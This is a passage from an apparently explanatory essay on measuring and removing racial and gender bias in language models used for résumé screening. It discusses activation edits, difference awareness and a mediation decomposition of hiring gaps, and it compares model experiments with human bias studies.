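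The result gives good reason not to assume that less information about race always means less bias. But it depends on "black" and "white" being able to mean either a colour or a race, an ambiguity that résumés rarely contain. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. Some of the original pairings may also reflect colour rather than race, since revolvers are often black, and the researchers deliberately counted any pairing that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. They tested only Llama 3 models, and their tasks involved no decisions about people.

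The study also corrected a model that had failed to recognise race, whereas Karvonen and Marks removed race after a model had recognised it. Their hiring gaps moved close to zero. If awareness of race had been suppressing a strong bias against Black names, removing it should have exposed that bias.

A matched-pair test can still miss some harms of this kind, because both versions of a résumé contain the same address, hobbies and phrasing. A model might mark candidates down for details that are more common among Black applicants, while its use of race counteracts this. Removing race could then make real outcomes worse, even though the matched pairs still showed no gap. Checking for this requires real applications from different groups and an independent measure of the applicants' qualifications.

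Group differences are also sometimes relevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about facts or values and found that existing ways of reducing bias may make models worse at recognising such differences.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have information about differences between groups but default to treating everyone the same because that is easier. Results improved across four benchmarks and ten models when the models identified any relevant difference before making a decision. This method depends on the model still having that information, so it would not work for gender differences if an edit had erased gender from the model.

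Describing discrimination also requires information about groups. In one example from Bhargava and colleagues, two equally qualified people apply to interview for a job as a field service technician. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the candidate from the privileged group when asked who was *likely* to be picked, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who *should* be picked. A model with no access to information about race could not answer the first question properly.

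It is sensible to limit the edit to tasks where group membership should make no difference. For example, an employer can remove information about race and gender when a model screens résumés, but keep it when the same model answers a question about pregnancy or the history of segregation. This doesn't settle disputed cases, such as whether an employer should favour a disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified. Bhargava and colleagues use equal treatment as their standard for such decisions, but acknowledge that it conflicts with some theories of fairness.

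### Where the comparison with people fails

A researcher can copy a language model, edit one copy, and give both copies the same résumés. If the settings remove randomness from the model's answers, any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the edit. Psychologists can't test a person twice in exactly the same state, because people remember the first bias test, get better at it and have new experiences before the next one.

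Experiments on models can need far fewer cases than studies of people, because the researcher can compare the decisions of the original model and its edited copy on the same résumé. To detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in an evenly split decision, a study of people would need about 17,400 participants in each group. For a model, about 3,500 résumés are enough if the edit changes one decision in ten.

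A researcher can also measure how much of a bias passes through a particular representation. Mediation analysis in human studies can't do this directly, because nobody can set a person's associations to a chosen value. In a model, the swap that Nguyen and Tan used does almost exactly that. Let $D(n, z)$ be the interview rate when the résumés carry name $n$ and the component that represents gender has the value $z$. With $m$ for a man's name and $f$ for a woman's, the total gap splits into two parts:

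$$D(m, z_m) - D(f, z_f) = \big[D(m, z_m) - D(m, z_f)\big] + \big[D(m, z_f) - D(f, z_f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect that passes through the component, and the second is the rest of the name's effect. Suppose the model invites 50% of applicants with men's names and 44% of those with women's names. If we keep the men's names but set the component to the value it takes for women's names, and the model then invites 45%, 5 of the 6 percentage points pass through the component. The remaining point must pass through something else, such as a copy of the information elsewhere in the model.

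In this experiment, the swapped component may carry other information along with gender. The model may also respond oddly to a man's name with a woman's component, because that combination never occurs in ordinary use. Control swaps between two men's names would help detect both problems. If a commercial model's activations are private, only its developer can run the experiment.

Testing one model on thousands of résumés also gives a precise result for that model only, much as testing one person thousands of times would reveal little about anyone else. Psychologists usually have the opposite problem, with many people and a few imprecise measurements of each.
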